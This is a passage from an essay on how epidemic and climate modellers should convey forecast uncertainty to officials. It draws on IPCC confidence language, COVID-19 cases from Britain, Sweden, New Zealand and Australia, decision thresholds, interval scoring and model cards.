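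Nguyen's advice to modellers is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". He takes two methods from the IPCC. One is to give each finding a confidence level, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well sources agree. The other is to adjust the model's results using expert judgement.

In the IPCC's fifth assessment report, 90% of model runs for very high emissions fell between 2.6 and 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. Because the models shared some faults, the IPCC called this range only "likely", meaning at least 66% probable. If the probability were exactly 66% and the outcomes followed a bell curve, the 90% range would be about 1.8 to 5.6°C. Keeping the numbers and changing the label was honest, but many readers pay more attention to the numbers.

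Such an adjustment could change a decision. Nguyen imagines an epidemiologist who gives a range for hospital demand and lowers its probability from 95% to 80%. If the range is 400 to 1,600 beds and a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, the right number of beds rises from 1,250 to about 1,390.

One objection is that nobody had time for this in March 2020. Nguyen replies that it needs no new data or computing power, and that the Imperial team already knew its model well from years of work on influenza. That reply is convincing for a short statement of confidence, but getting dozens of authors to agree on adjusted figures would take longer.

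Another objection is that adjustment lets personal opinions into the science. An anxious modeller might raise every projection, and nobody could reproduce the reasoning as they could rerun the code. Nguyen answers that modellers already use judgement when they build a model, and that others can check an adjustment if the modeller states it and explains the reason. He adds that an error produced mechanically is still an error. Statistical methods can make some adjustments automatically by comparing past projections with what happened, but they need data that did not exist in mid-March 2020.

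I would put more weight on a different worry, that experts may adjust too little.

 

People are usually too sure of their own estimates, as Yaniv and Foster's participants were. Modellers who have spent years on a model may also be slow to see its faults. Nguyen accepts that colleagues from other fields could act as a check. He bases his proposals on argument and on the IPCC's experience, and did not test whether ministers understand a projection better when it comes with a level of confidence.

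### Every range leaves something out

Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, think IPCC-style confidence terms are probably "no panacea". They argue that modellers always "domesticate" uncertainty, making the problem manageable by selecting and structuring some uncertainties and ignoring the rest. Drivers do something similar when they set off without checking that the wheels are properly attached.

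Modellers may leave something out, even if it is likely, because it belongs to another discipline, would make the model unstable or doesn't fit the software. An epidemiologist, for example, may ignore what happens to hospitals after months at nearly full capacity, although this could be the health minister's main concern. On this view, forecasters can't avoid narrowing the range, but they can ask whether they have left out something officials need.

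Including every process in the model doesn't solve the problem. Thorén and Gerlee describe a detailed simulation of Sweden that drew on eight fields, from demography to hospital logistics. In April 2020 it projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if the existing measures continued. About 6,000 people had died by the end of May, with no major change in the restrictions. Thorén and Gerlee argue that each added process brought in more numbers that were poorly known. They acknowledge other possible explanations, so this one failure doesn't show that detailed models are worse in general.

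Thorén and Gerlee recommend fitting the model to the responsibilities of the official who will use it. If the fit is very good, the official may not need to know much about the model. Otherwise, the official has to know what the model leaves out, such as the social harms of a lockdown, and add it. They therefore want officials and modellers to work together while the model is being built.

*The role of the mathematical sciences in supporting the COVID-19 response* (McCaw and Plank, 2023) gives an example of what this can achieve. In 2021 New Zealand's government asked modellers how quarantine-free travel from Australia would affect the risk of an outbreak. Australia had so few cases that the travellers themselves posed little risk. But while setting up the model, the team realised that the quarantine rooms these travellers no longer needed would go to people from countries with far more infections.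 This was the main danger, and a precise answer to the original question would have missed it.

McCaw, who advised the Australian government, and Plank, who advised New Zealand's, also defend very wide ranges. Officials who see a very wide interval near the peak of a wave learn that nobody can predict the next few weeks with confidence, and McCaw and Plank consider that valuable in itself. It is valuable if officials can act on it, for instance by delaying a decision that would be hard to reverse. A modeller who narrowed the range to look more helpful would hide the reason for the delay.

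New Zealand's experience suggests that governments can act on a range even when the top is five times the bottom. In August 2020 a case appeared in Auckland with no known link to the border, and modellers estimated that 10 to 50 people were already infected. The government tightened restrictions in the city immediately. After another unexplained case in November, the estimate was 4 to 20. Genetic evidence pointed to a probable source, and new research suggested that contact tracing worked well, so the government avoided a lockdown. This account comes from the modellers, who are likely to remember their successes better than their failures.

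### Stressing the worst case to prompt action

Some advisers narrow a range by giving only its alarming end. One expert interviewed by Rostami-Tabar and colleagues said that people use forecasts, however poor, "to sell the message, such as vaccinations". Another recalled media reports, "with no nuance", that scientists expected something terrible, and feared that the reports would cause panic.

The argument for narrowing the range or leaving it out is that doing so may save lives. But Kreps and Kriner's experiments suggest that alarm may win support at first and lose it later. Whether the early gain is worth it depends on how long the crisis lasts and how far compliance later falls. Suppose an honest message persuades 70% of people to follow the rules in each of three waves, while an exaggerated one persuades 80% in the first. If compliance then falls to 60% in the other two waves, the exaggerated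 message averages 67%, which is worse than the honest one. If it falls only to 68%, the average is 72%, which is better. The experiments can't show which outcome is more realistic.

Higher compliance isn't always a benefit either. Closing schools and businesses does harm, and people can't judge whether the sacrifice is reasonable if advisers have exaggerated the danger. Manski's list of practices that produce incredible certitude includes choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, and the practice has the same effect when advisers mean well.

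Honest advice can also be alarming. Nguyen notes that an adviser may have medium confidence in a narrow range and high confidence in a wider one that still calls for immediate action. For example, even if demand for intensive care had been half what *Report 9* projected under the best mitigation policy, hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. Advisers can also present a worst case openly, as long as they explain why they find it plausible.

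Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026) reports Manski's view that both mainstream and contrarian climate scientists claim more certainty than the science supports. He would treat climate policy as insurance against catastrophe. People buy insurance because they don't know what will happen, so an adviser who wants action doesn't need to hide the uncertainty.

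### Sharing the burden

Intermediaries can help modellers and ministers settle these questions. New Zealand's chief science advisors explained modelling results to ministers, and by early 2021 a steering group from several agencies was passing questions and answers between modellers and policymakers. McCaw and Plank report that some officials at first treated models as crystal balls while others dismissed them, and that understanding improved over time. But an intermediary can leave out the range when briefing a minister, so it helps to send a short written version that the intermediary may not shorten further. Silva and colleagues recommend building these relationships before an emergency, when people have time to learn each other's methods.

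Governments can also agree in advance which results would lead to which actions. Suppose opening an emergency ward costs 1 million pounds, and not having it in a surge would do harm the government values at 5 million. The government should then open the ward if the chance of needing it exceeds 20%. If ministers publish that threshold beforehand, modellers only have to report the probability, and neither side can move the threshold later to get the answer it wants.

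A threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty. In the earlier hospital example, raising the central estimate by 10% moved the chance of a shortage from about 16% to 25%, which would be enough to open the ward. A new variant may also make an old threshold unsuitable. Ministers therefore need the freedom to override a threshold, and should have to publish their reasons when they do.

Australia agreed in advance which results modellers would produce, but not how the government would respond to them. The national surveillance plan listed the outputs, and a group of modellers reviewed the methods and results every week. This makes it harder to drop a chart simply because its message is unwelcome.

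Publishing forecasters' past errors, and how often outcomes fell within their ranges, would weaken the incentive to look precise. Thompson and colleagues suggest using past performance to compare models that make short-term predictions, and to decide how much weight each should get in a combined forecast. A common score for 90% ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times how far the outcome fell outside it, and lower scores are better. If one team projects 900 to 1,100 beds and another projects 500 to 2,000, an outcome of 1,050 gives them scores of 200 and 1,500. An outcome of 1,300 gives them 4,200 and 1,500. Over many forecasts, the first team benefits from its narrow range only if outcomes usually fall within it. The method works less well for long-term scenarios and new diseases.

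Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest publishing a "model card" with each forecast, listing its data, assumptions and limits, and the person or organisation responsible for it. Silva and colleagues would add a list of conclusions that the results do not support. For *Report 9*, that list could have included "2.2 million Americans will die".

A government could go further and name who may quote which figure. The chief medical officer might present the worst case, always with its conditions, while the health minister used the planning figure. One of Rostami-Tabar and colleagues' interviewees also wanted to control access, saying that published forecasts "shouldn't just be consumed by anyone for any reason". Restricting access may be necessary in a war, where an armed group could use a forecast of where refugees will go to attack them, but in an epidemic it would let a government withhold an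 inconvenient range. New Zealand's modellers published their reports at the same time as the decisions they informed, so that anyone who doubted the minister's figure could look up the rest of the range.
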